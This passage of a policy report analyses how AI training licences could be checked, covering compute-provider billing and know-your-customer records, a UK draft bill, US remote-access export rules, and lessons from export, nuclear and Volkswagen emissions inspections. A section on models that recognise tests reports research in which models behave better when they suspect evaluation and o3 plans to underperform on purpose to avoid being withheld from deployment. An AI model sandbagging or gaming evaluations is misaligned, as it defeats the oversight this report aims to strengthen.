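The provider does know how many chips it rented out and for how long, because it charges by the hour. One of Larkfield's chips, working at its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A customer would therefore need at least about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $5 million at $1.80 per chip-hour. A law could require the licence check when a customer's rentals reach that number of chip-hours.

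Larkfield would reach the threshold in just under six days at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation it would have used only 4 × 10^24 FLOP by then, so the provider would be asking for a licence early. Asking too early is little trouble, and it is better than asking after an unlawful run. In practice, a customer ordering 20,000 chips for six weeks would show its licence before it started.

The figure would also apply to companies that don't train models. A business that runs a popular chatbot can use 2.8 million chip-hours answering its users' questions. The business would need a way to tell the provider that it wasn't doing a training run above the threshold, and the provider would need a way to check.

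### What providers can observe

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already hold much of the information they would need. Billing records show how much compute a customer has used, and basic technical data show how the hardware is working. With this information, they think a provider could probably distinguish a large training run from the use of a finished model without reading the customer's code or data. But this was a feasibility analysis, and they say it is still an unsolved problem to make the classification robust when customers try to disguise their work.

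With today's methods, a provider can't verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular test, unless the provider can see the customer's code and data.

The provider could give officials a second way to check whether Larkfield had kept to the FLOP cap in its draft licence conditions. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 21 million chip-hours. If the invoices showed 31 million, Larkfield would have to explain the difference. The provider could also report whether the chips went idle after a stop rule applied. It couldn't report the model's score on the hacking test, which is what triggers the rule.

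A developer that rents chips from several providers might need a licence for its total use, but each provider would see only its own share and might not know to ask for one. Officials would have to combine the providers' records, so providers should identify customers in the same way, for example by company registration number, and report use well below the level at which a licence is required.

Some developers provide their own computing or have a very close partnership with a provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company couldn't avoid those duties by calling its computing internal. The law can be written that way, but a company checking its own licence adds no independent evidence, so officials would have to inspect it themselves.

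### What know-your-customer checks add

Technical data show that somebody is training a large model, and know-your-customer checks establish who it is. Banks must verify their customers' identities and keep records so that investigators can trace money to a person. A compute provider's records could connect a training run to a company in the same way, and nobody can be prosecuted without that connection.

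The provider's checks on intended use are weaker than its checks on ownership. Larkfield can prove who owns it with documents from a public register, but no register records what it intends to do with the chips. The provider can ask, and compare the answer with what it later sees. If Larkfield said it would only run a finished model, but the technical data looked like training, the provider would have reason to ask again.

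Intermediaries make it hard for a provider to know even who is using its chips. Its customer may rent the chips on to others or use them to train models for someone else, so the provider needs to know its customer's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle a provider to that information. A licensing law should therefore require every intermediary to pass on the identity of anyone using compute above the reporting level.

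### Clause 12 of the UK bill

ControlAI's draft bill would impose reporting duties on compute providers without requiring them to hold a licence. Under clause 12 of the May text, the Home Secretary could designate any company that produces, supplies, controls or makes available compute in the UK, giving priority to those with a significant share of the country's compute. The definition is wide enough to include chip sellers as well as cloud companies.

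A designated provider would have to keep a register of the people it supplies, recording each person's identity, the amount of compute supplied, and its purpose "so far as is known to the provider". The Home Secretary could ask for the register at any time.

Those quoted words weaken the duty considerably. A provider that never asks what its customers are doing could comply by writing "unknown" beside every name. The clause also doesn't require it to verify anyone's identity. A better clause would require the provider to question every customer above a stated size and check the answers against documents and its own technical data.

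The register might also not record how long a customer used the chips. The bill defines compute as a capacity to perform operations, so an entry could show that Larkfield had 20,000 chips but not whether it had them for an hour or 43 days. Recording chip-hours would be more useful.

Providers would also file regular returns giving their total capacity, any material change in how it was distributed, and the proportion going to each customer whose share exceeded a prescribed level. Measuring by share could leave out large customers and include very small ones. If the level were 10%, a provider with 100,000 chips would have to list Larkfield, which would be using 20,000 of them, but a provider with 400,000 chips would not have to list Larkfield for using the same number. A provider with 50 chips would have to list a customer using ten. The regulations should prescribe an absolute amount instead,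 which the present wording doesn't seem to allow.

Clause 12 would also require every provider, designated or not, to tell the Home Secretary if it knows or suspects that someone is using its compute for an offence under the bill. The government would have to publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion.

That guidance would be hard to write because the bill prohibits developing superintelligence, and work that would make it easier to build, rather than large training runs themselves. A provider can't tell from invoices and power use whether a model is getting better at manipulating people. Under a licensing law, the provider could look up whether a customer training above the threshold had a licence, and report any that didn't.

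A provider that, without a reasonable excuse, failed to keep the register, send returns or report a suspicion would face a civil penalty rather than prosecution, unless it had also committed the false-information offence in clause 19. The draft doesn't specify whether compute is "made available" where the chips are or where the customer is, so it isn't clear how the clause would apply to a British developer that rented chips in Norway.

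### The US rules at the end of 2026

The United States has tried several ways of controlling rented compute, and most of them never took effect.

| Measure | Whom it concerns | What it requires or would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal (January 2024) | US cloud providers | Identify foreign customers, and report those that train highly capable models | Still a proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025 |
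| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Exporters of advanced chips and model parameters | Get a licence for exports worldwide, with exceptions | Never enforced, and rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
| H200 licensing rule (January 2026) | Exporters of H200 and similar chips to China and Macau | Certify the buyer's customer checks and list its remote users | Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled items, and those who serve them | Would let BIS require licences for remote access | Passed the House in January 2026, but not enacted |
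| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip suppliers and overseas data centres | Get a licence before supplying large amounts of compute to certain companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The 2024 proposal would have covered only foreign customers. If Larkfield were an American company renting from an American provider, the provider would not have had to identify it. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who rent as much compute as frontier models need. A training licence would need that extension.

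The AI Diffusion Rule included something closer to a provider licence. Officials could approve a data centre operator in advance as a "validated end user", and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a separate licence each time. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this authorisation and the control on model parameters among the provisions that the rescission removed.

The H200 rule, which BIS published in January 2026, attaches conditions on remote access to chip export licences. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also list the buyer's remote users who are in China, Russia or six other specified places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The application must commit the receiving data centre to limiting how it rents out the chips,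 both for training and for running finished models.

The exporter's list of remote users covers only those known at the time of the application. The list could be accurate when it was made, and the data centre could take on a new customer a week later. The US duty to correct earlier statements helps only if the data centre tells the exporter about the change. The exporter also vouches for checks that another company will carry out in another country. BIS intends to confirm the certifications routinely, but there may be few left to confirm. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has told investors it no longer sells licensed H200s to China.

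### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre there if it knows that the centre will give a "significant volume of computing power" to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

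The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Larkfield's chips would score 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 each, so 750 of them would reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives the same figure for Nvidia's H100 or H200. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a customer just below the threshold couldn't complete a run of that size within a year.

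The 750 chips can be in one data centre or spread across several linked ones that share work. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre in Thailand starts renting to a Chinese company next year, the centre's owner or operator must get authorisation then. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

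BIS has made it risky for suppliers not to ask questions. A supplier should keep records of the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, advising suppliers that the law will presume they know of a prohibited use. Clause 12 of the UK bill would benefit from a similar rule, because a provider that asked no questions would rarely suspect anything.

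The rule also covers some intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it applies when a customer uses the compute to train or supply models for a restricted company. A data centre must therefore find out who a model is for, as well as who is paying for the compute.

The rule is useful as a model for training licences mainly because of these mechanisms. Whether it requires a licence depends on the customer's nationality. A provider would need one to rent 800 chips in Brazil to a Chinese university spin-off running weather simulations, but an American company could train an extremely dangerous model on 20,000 chips nearby without one.

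### Doubts about the legal authority

The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. According to the National Law Review, BIS now maintains that an October 2023 export rule already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with its support for a bill to create the power to restrict such rentals.

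The rule has a stronger legal basis when a supplier ships new chips, because export law already lets BIS require licences for particular end uses. The basis is weaker when a data centre takes on a new customer and no chip moves. US regulations treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, so BIS could argue that a new rental is such a change, but a court might doubt that renting out a chip for a few weeks qualifies.

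The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). BIS would still have to write the rules, because the Act would impose no licence requirement itself. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the rules would depend on a finding that use of the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

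The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Because negligence is enough, a customer that carelessly failed to find out which chips its cloud service used might fit the definition.

The Senate's version is also narrower in how it defines cloud infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the definition should be widened. The Senate may not take up the Act, which isn't one of the three chip bills that, according to Eastland, congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence package. Like the Sanders and Casar bills, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

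### When the customer lies to the provider

All of these designs rely on customers' answers. Suppose Larkfield has no training licence, tells its provider that it will use the 20,000 chips to operate a finished chatbot, and then starts its 43-day training run. It has broken the ban on unlicensed training, but prosecutors may find it easier to prove the lie than the size of the run. They might also discover the lie before the run passes the threshold.

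The British and American false-information offences would apply to such a lie only in some circumstances:

| What Larkfield does | British sanctions wording | US export wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to officials in its own licence application | Covered | Covered |
| Lies to the provider, knowing that the provider will repeat it in an application of its own | Covered if Larkfield's purpose was to help obtain that licence | Covered, as a statement made through someone else |
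| Lies to the provider, which keeps the answer in its files | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Regulation 68 covers lies that help another applicant because it includes the words "whether for P or anyone else", where P is the person who gives the information. The prosecution must still show that the lie was told to obtain a licence, and Larkfield would argue that it only wanted chips.

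The American rule handles intermediaries better because it covers statements that reach officials indirectly. But a provider may keep a know-your-customer form on file for years without any official seeing it.

The November rule requires a licence when the supplier has knowledge of the restricted use. If a customer lies well enough that the supplier doesn't know and has no reason to suspect, the supplier may break no rule by supplying the chips. It would then be difficult to accuse the customer of causing the supplier's violation, because there wouldn't be one.

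Clause 19 of the UK bill leaves much the same gap. The clause makes it an offence to give false information "under" clause 12 in order to conceal something. Only the provider has duties under clause 12, so if Larkfield, the customer, lied and the provider honestly copied the lie into its register, a court might well decide that neither had committed the offence. Ordinary fraud law would be an awkward substitute, because Larkfield pays its bill in full and the provider loses nothing.

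An AI statute should therefore make it a separate offence to knowingly or recklessly give a compute provider materially false or misleading information in order to obtain compute or to influence a legally required check. Information would be material if it could affect whether the provider supplied the chips, asked for a licence or made a report. Borrowing the American wording on indirect statements would cover a lie that reached the provider through a reseller.

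The offence should apply only to orders above the reporting level. Otherwise a student who exaggerated on a sign-up form for a single chip would be committing a crime. The form should also warn the customer that a false answer is an offence, so that Larkfield couldn't claim it had misunderstood the purpose of the question.

A customer's true answer can become false if its plans change. Larkfield might rent the chips to run its chatbot, then decide a month later to train a new model on them. It should have to tell the provider before it starts training, and the provider should then ask for the licence.

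### Privacy, confidentiality and cost

A record of who uses large amounts of compute is commercially valuable. If a competitor learned that Larkfield had booked 20,000 chips for six weeks, it could guess when Larkfield's next model would appear. Some of the largest providers also develop AI models, so Larkfield may have to give its answers to a competitor.

The UK bill would allow information obtained under clause 12 to be used only for functions under the Act and for investigating or prosecuting offences under it. That would stop the Home Secretary from passing the register to the tax authorities. But the restriction seems to limit only the government, so a licensing law should also forbid providers from using customers' answers for their own research or sales.

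For most purposes, officials would need only the customer's identity, how many chip-hours it used and the general type of work. These reveal much less than the customer's data or code. A hospital might process patients' records on rented chips, and letting the provider read them to check that the hospital wasn't secretly training a large model would do more harm than good.

The cost of checking customers depends mainly on the threshold at which checks begin. Suppose a thorough check of a customer's ownership and purpose costs $20,000. That would add 0.4% to the bill of a customer spending $5 million, but it would be 20 times the bill of one spending $1,000. Know-your-customer checks starting at 2.8 million chip-hours would affect few customers, and a simple identity check at a lower threshold would reveal most orders split between providers.

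The larger cost may be lost business. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight, and that a scheme needs international adoption to succeed. The United States can partly avoid the problem because overseas data centres want chips that fall under its export rules. Britain has no comparable power over them. Parliament could require British companies to have a licence to train anywhere in the world, but if Larkfield rented chips in Norway, British officials would need the provider or the Norwegian government to give them the records.

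## How do existing regimes check licensees, and what changes with AI training?

Prosecutors can charge a licensee with a licence offence only after someone discovers that it lied or broke a condition. To find violations, export officials visit a small sample of buyers, nuclear regulators keep inspectors at every plant, and vehicle regulators test cars in a laboratory. The nuclear approach would suit AI training best, because a run lasts only weeks and most of the evidence stays inside the developer's buildings. But even a full-time on-site inspector could measure only the amount of computation, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

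### Export controls: visits to a sample of buyers

US officials can visit a foreign buyer before deciding on a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* says these visits are meant to establish who the buyer is and whether it is reliable, and to substantiate what the applicant wrote. If the buyer or its government prevents the visit, officials take that into account. An AI authority should copy this rule. Larkfield, the fictional developer with 20,000 chips and a planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would then damage its application if it refused to let officials count the chips.

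These visits are rare. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security made 54 in the 2025 fiscal year and processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly one visit for every 560 applications. For the other applications, officials relied on documents, intelligence and what they already knew about the companies.

BIS makes many more visits after the goods have shipped, 1,786 in the same fiscal year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how these visits work. A specialist picks a shipment that looks risky and tells the foreign government or the company that a check is coming. An officer, usually based at a US embassy, then goes to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as the licence allows.

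If a buyer has already sent a machine tool to another country, advance notice of an inspection does little harm, because the tool will still be missing when the officer arrives. Notice would do a lot of harm in a data centre, because with a day's warning Larkfield could stop an unlicensed run and have its 20,000 chips running a harmless program, such as a weather forecast, when the officer arrived.

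In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, BIS made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 of them and could not complete another 94, for example because they couldn't find the business or the goods. The State Department, which licenses exports of military equipment, gets worse results. A little under a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials choose suspicious cases to check, so these figures don't show how common violations are among all exporters.

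The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one in 10,000. Much of that trade presumably needed no licence, so the ratio understates the coverage of licensed goods.

BIS has less excuse for how it handled the checks it did select. Of the 642 selected over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the audit. Specialists had also failed to put the Chinese companies involved in 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list, so officials considering those companies' next licence might not have known about the problem.

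Staffing and software explain some of this. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One checked the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, although its workload has grown considerably since.

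Officials can use records to check much of what they can't check by visiting. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020), they can demand the books and records that the regulations require people to keep, including people outside the United States. Records that an exporter doesn't control, such as the shipping company's, the bank's and the customs declaration, can also expose a lie about a shipment. If the license application names a factory in Malaysia but the shipping company delivered to a warehouse in Hong Kong, officials can see that something is wrong without visiting either place.

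An AI authority could also easily repeat the mistake of assigning inspections to officials who promote business. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS sometimes asks trade-promotion staff to check foreign companies, so the same official might introduce a firearms distributor to American exporters and later have to inspect it. Governments are now competing for AI data centres, and the ministry that persuaded Larkfield to build one should not supply the inspectors.

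### Nuclear power: inspectors at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They walk through the plant, watch maintenance and tests, and follow up when something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices visit for larger inspections. If the operator records a valve as open, an inspector can go and look at it.

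NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts routine inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. NRC (2026) then announced in March that a new programme will cut this by about 38%, to roughly 1,250 hours, but keep the two resident inspectors. Inspectors will also do some of the work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

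The NRC is also giving operators a larger role in security drills, in which mock attackers try to get past a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028 and will watch while operators run them.

The NRC's staff defended the cut in inspection hours with 25 years of data. Since 2000, the annual number of events that could have led towards a serious accident has fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. This is the right kind of evidence, whether or not it justifies the whole cut. Nobody has comparable records for large training runs, so an AI authority would have no similar reason to start with light inspection.

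Even inspectors with long experience can disagree. The NRC's four regions used to report very different numbers of minor problems, partly because inspectors disagreed about which were too small to record. The gap peaked in 2013, and the NRC responded with new guidance and training. Inspectors of AI training would have much less shared experience, which is another reason to prefer a condition that depends on a score and a time over one that tells the developer to keep risk acceptable.

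Operators also have a stricter duty to be truthful than exporters do. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires information that an applicant or licensee gives the commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", and applies the same standard to records that the licensee must keep. If Larkfield reported only the 12% from its four hacking tests, the statement might not be false, but it would plainly be incomplete. The nuclear wording would also cover a false entry in a log that Larkfield had to keep but never sent to anyone, and it does not mention knowledge or recklessness.

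Nuclear regulators also benefit from being able to weigh the dangerous material. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 512 kg, the plant must explain the missing 8 kg. The cause may be innocent, such as material stuck in pipes or errors in the scales, but the operator can't change the amount of uranium at the plant by editing a file.

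### Vehicle emissions: tests of the product

A manufacturer can't sell a new model of car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the model meets pollution limits. The manufacturer tests sample cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, and sends the EPA the results with a description of the emission controls. The EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory and compares its results with the manufacturer's.

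Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for about six years. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen did not disclose this in its applications for approval, although manufacturers must disclose any device that reduces the effect of the controls.

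The discovery came from outside the EPA. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

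The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen first gave regulators technical excuses. In September 2015, after they threatened not to certify its next models, it admitted what it had done. The EPA's first notice covered about 480,000 cars. That month the agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, which it did not intend to disclose in advance.

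The EPA's own laboratory had not helped because it repeated the test that the software recognised. The same could happen with Larkfield's application. An outside laboratory that repeated Larkfield's hacking tests with the same tasks and settings would catch an employee who had changed the scores, but not a model that behaved differently whenever it was tested.

The road tests also needed no cooperation from Volkswagen, because the cars were already on sale. Outsiders can test an AI model once its developer has released it, but they have nothing to test during training.

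### How a training run compares

| | Exports | Nuclear power | Cars | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Goods that cross a border | A plant and its fuel | Cars on public roads | A data centre, which looks the same whatever it is running |
| Main unit | Number and value of items | Mass of material, readings from equipment | Grams of pollutant per mile | FLOP |
| Who holds the evidence | Exporter, shipper, customs, buyer | Operator, with inspectors on site | Manufacturer, and anyone with a car | Developer, and in part its compute provider |
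| When officials usually check | Before the licence or after shipment | All year | Before sale and during use | They would need to check during the run |
| Can they recover the product? | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, by recalling the cars | No, once someone has copied it |
| Does the unit track the danger? | Partly | Closely | Closely | Loosely |

Timing is the clearest practical difference. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an export licence in 2025, while Larkfield's whole training run takes 43. An authority could make Larkfield wait for its licence, but it couldn't take 62 days to investigate a suspicious test result, because the run would be over by then. A backlog like the one in the China audit would make checks during the run worthless.

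A breach could also be over quickly, especially if somebody copied the model's parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is an 800-gigabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in about 11 minutes. Volkswagen could recall its cars because each was registered to an owner, but nobody can recall a file without knowing how many copies exist.

Inspectors would therefore have to be there during the run. This needn't be expensive. At the NRC's old rate of 2,012 hours a year, a 43-day run would get about 237 hours of inspection. If each hour cost $300, the total would be about $71,000, or 0.2% of the $37 million Larkfield spends on chip time. Even ten times as much inspection would add about 2% to the chip cost.

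It is less clear what the inspectors would look at. An inspector can check whether a valve is open without relying on the operator's records, but most of the evidence about a training run is recorded by the developer's own computers. An employee with enough access could alter a log or direct an inspector to the wrong one. If Larkfield rents its chips, officials can also check the compute provider's invoices. If it owns them, officials may have little independent evidence beyond the electricity bill, unless they use the technical methods that researchers have proposed for checking runs.

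Officials could still use the fuel plant's accounting method. Larkfield's 20,000 chips provide about 20.8 million chip-hours during the run. If its logs account for 19 million, Larkfield must explain the other 1.8 million. Repairs might be the reason, but at 40% utilisation those hours would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The method is weaker here than at the fuel plant because Larkfield could claim that the licensed run used the missing hours, whereas a plant can't claim that missing uranium is in a container that inspectors have already weighed.

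### Why FLOP is a loose measure of danger

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. Physics roughly determines this amount, so an official who finds 8 kg missing knows how serious the loss is, and the same loss would be just as serious next year.

A FLOP count has no such fixed meaning. Heim and Koessler describe an imperfect link between training compute and risk. More compute usually reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data. Lower loss usually brings greater capabilities, though some appear suddenly or get worse for a while as loss falls. Greater capabilities usually bring more risk, but the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

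Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation that a compute threshold count only pre-training is now outdated, because later training is no longer always small. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. When they wrote, it was by far the largest stage, and later training usually took about 1% as much compute. They knew that later training could matter far more than its size suggested, because they cited estimates that later improvements could be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. In July 2025, the developer xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. If Larkfield's licence counted only pre-training, Larkfield could double its total training compute without exceeding the cap.

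Counting all the training would fix that, but it wouldn't deal with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one. In its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training Qwen2.5-32B, an existing model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from DeepSeek's R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it a long course of reinforcement learning.

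DeepSeek's extra training used little compute. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated as six times parameters times tokens. If each of DeepSeek's examples was 10,000 tokens long and the model went through them all three times, the extra training took less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.1% more. The total for the finished model is still only about a third of a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

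Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, but in this case the stronger model's developer probably wouldn't have needed ControlAI's training licence either. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Solving mathematics problems isn't dangerous in itself, but the method isn't limited to mathematics.

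Developers can also leave the training unchanged and spend more compute when they use the model, for example by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses this extra compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the saving surely varies by task. It is likely to be large where a computer can check the answer, because hundreds of wrong attempts then cost only money. This partly applies to breaking into a network, since the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

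Heavier use would create a problem for licence conditions as well as thresholds. Suppose Larkfield's model completes 22% of the hacking tasks with one attempt at each, which is below the 30% at which its stop rule applies. With 50 attempts at each, it might complete 40%. The licence has to specify how many attempts the test allows, and a sensible authority would choose a number close to what a determined attacker could afford, which rises as chips get cheaper.

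Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control models in use, and found that providers already had commercial technology for 15 of them. But he judged none adequate against a state-level operator running the model itself. These methods would be more useful for stopping Larkfield's customers from misusing its model than for checking Larkfield.

Better algorithms further weaken any fixed threshold. Officials could lower it each year, as Casar's bill would allow, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms were improving, because developers keep many of their improvements secret. Heim and Koessler point out that there are also reasons to raise it. If models of a given size proved harmless, officials would be wasting their time on them.

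A regulator can still use a FLOP count to check whether a licensee trained for longer than it said it would, but has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Models that recognise a test

The Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on tests. Engineers there had to write software to detect laboratory tests, but a language model may detect a test even if nobody designed it to, because it was trained on a lot of text about AI and because many tests look artificial.

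Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell when they were being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test above a random real example 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a good deal since then, so they may well have caught up with humans.

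Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models would secretly break rules or hide information. Models did so less often when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test, and more often when the researchers removed that idea from the reasoning. Models may therefore behave worse in use than a low rate of bad behaviour in tests suggests.

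It would be more worrying for a licensing authority if a model hid what it could do. In one example OpenAI described from the same research, its o3 model came across a document stating that models would not be deployed if they scored above 50% on a chemistry test. In its reasoning, it planned to get six of the ten questions wrong. The situation was constructed, and the document gave the model an obvious reason to underperform, so the example doesn't show that models do this in ordinary tests. But Larkfield's stop rule has the same structure, since training stops if the model scores 30%. If the authority publishes its standard conditions, as it should for other reasons, later models will probably have read them.

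The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Examining a model's internal workings is not an easy alternative, because the methods for doing so cannot yet reliably prove anything to an outsider, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

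Volkswagen knew that its results were misleading. Larkfield might run every required test and report every score without knowing that the model could have done better. It would then have committed neither licence offence, even though its scores, while accurate, would mislead officials.

The licence conditions can reduce this risk by requiring extra training before the model is tested, a step Heim and Koessler recommend for evaluations generally. If engineers train a copy of Larkfield's model on hacking tasks for a few days, rewarding each success, the copy will probably show most of what it can do. The outside testers should also write new tasks that resemble real work and keep them secret, much as the EPA decided to do with its extra driving tests.

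Officials could also check how a model behaves in ordinary use, much as regulators can test a car on a public road. Developers often let their own staff use a new model for months before release, and the logs record how it behaves when nothing in particular suggests it is being tested. If the model finds a serious flaw in Larkfield's own network while helping an engineer with something else, a score of 12% on the official hacking test is weak evidence that its hacking ability is low.

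A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. A model may fail a task that it is able to do, but it is very unlikely to break into a test network without having that ability, unless it has seen the solution. An authority can therefore rely on a high score when it orders a pause, but should be much slower to treat a low score as proof of safety.

### What makes AI training easier to check

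In several other ways, inspectors of AI training would have an easier job than BIS. Most importantly, they would have few large runs to check. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The number has certainly grown since, but BIS carries out 1,840 checks a year in 73 countries, so an authority with a fraction of its resources could examine every licensed run rather than a sample.

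The equipment is also hard to hide and to replace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Officials could start with sales records and ask each buyer where its chips are. Machine tools have many more suppliers and customers, and uranium is mined in many countries.

Training runs leave unusually detailed records. A run that fails on day 30 can waste millions of dollars, so developers record which chips were working, how quickly the loss was falling and when they saved each copy of the parameters. To conceal an extra week of training, Larkfield would have to change thousands of entries in several systems and keep them consistent. People have falsified records on that scale, but usually with help from colleagues.

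Those colleagues can also provide evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do, alongside audits, software and hardware. A large run needs many skilled engineers, most of whom could easily find another job. An engineer who had seen the 34% score could tell an inspector about it informally, provided that the law protected her from dismissal and the inspector was on site.

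The number of runs may not stay small. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At $1.80 an hour per chip and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million. If the trend continues, the same run will cost about $3 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. An authority that kept the same threshold would then have to inspect a sample of runs, as BIS does with exports.

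## Which technical methods could show what a licensee trained?

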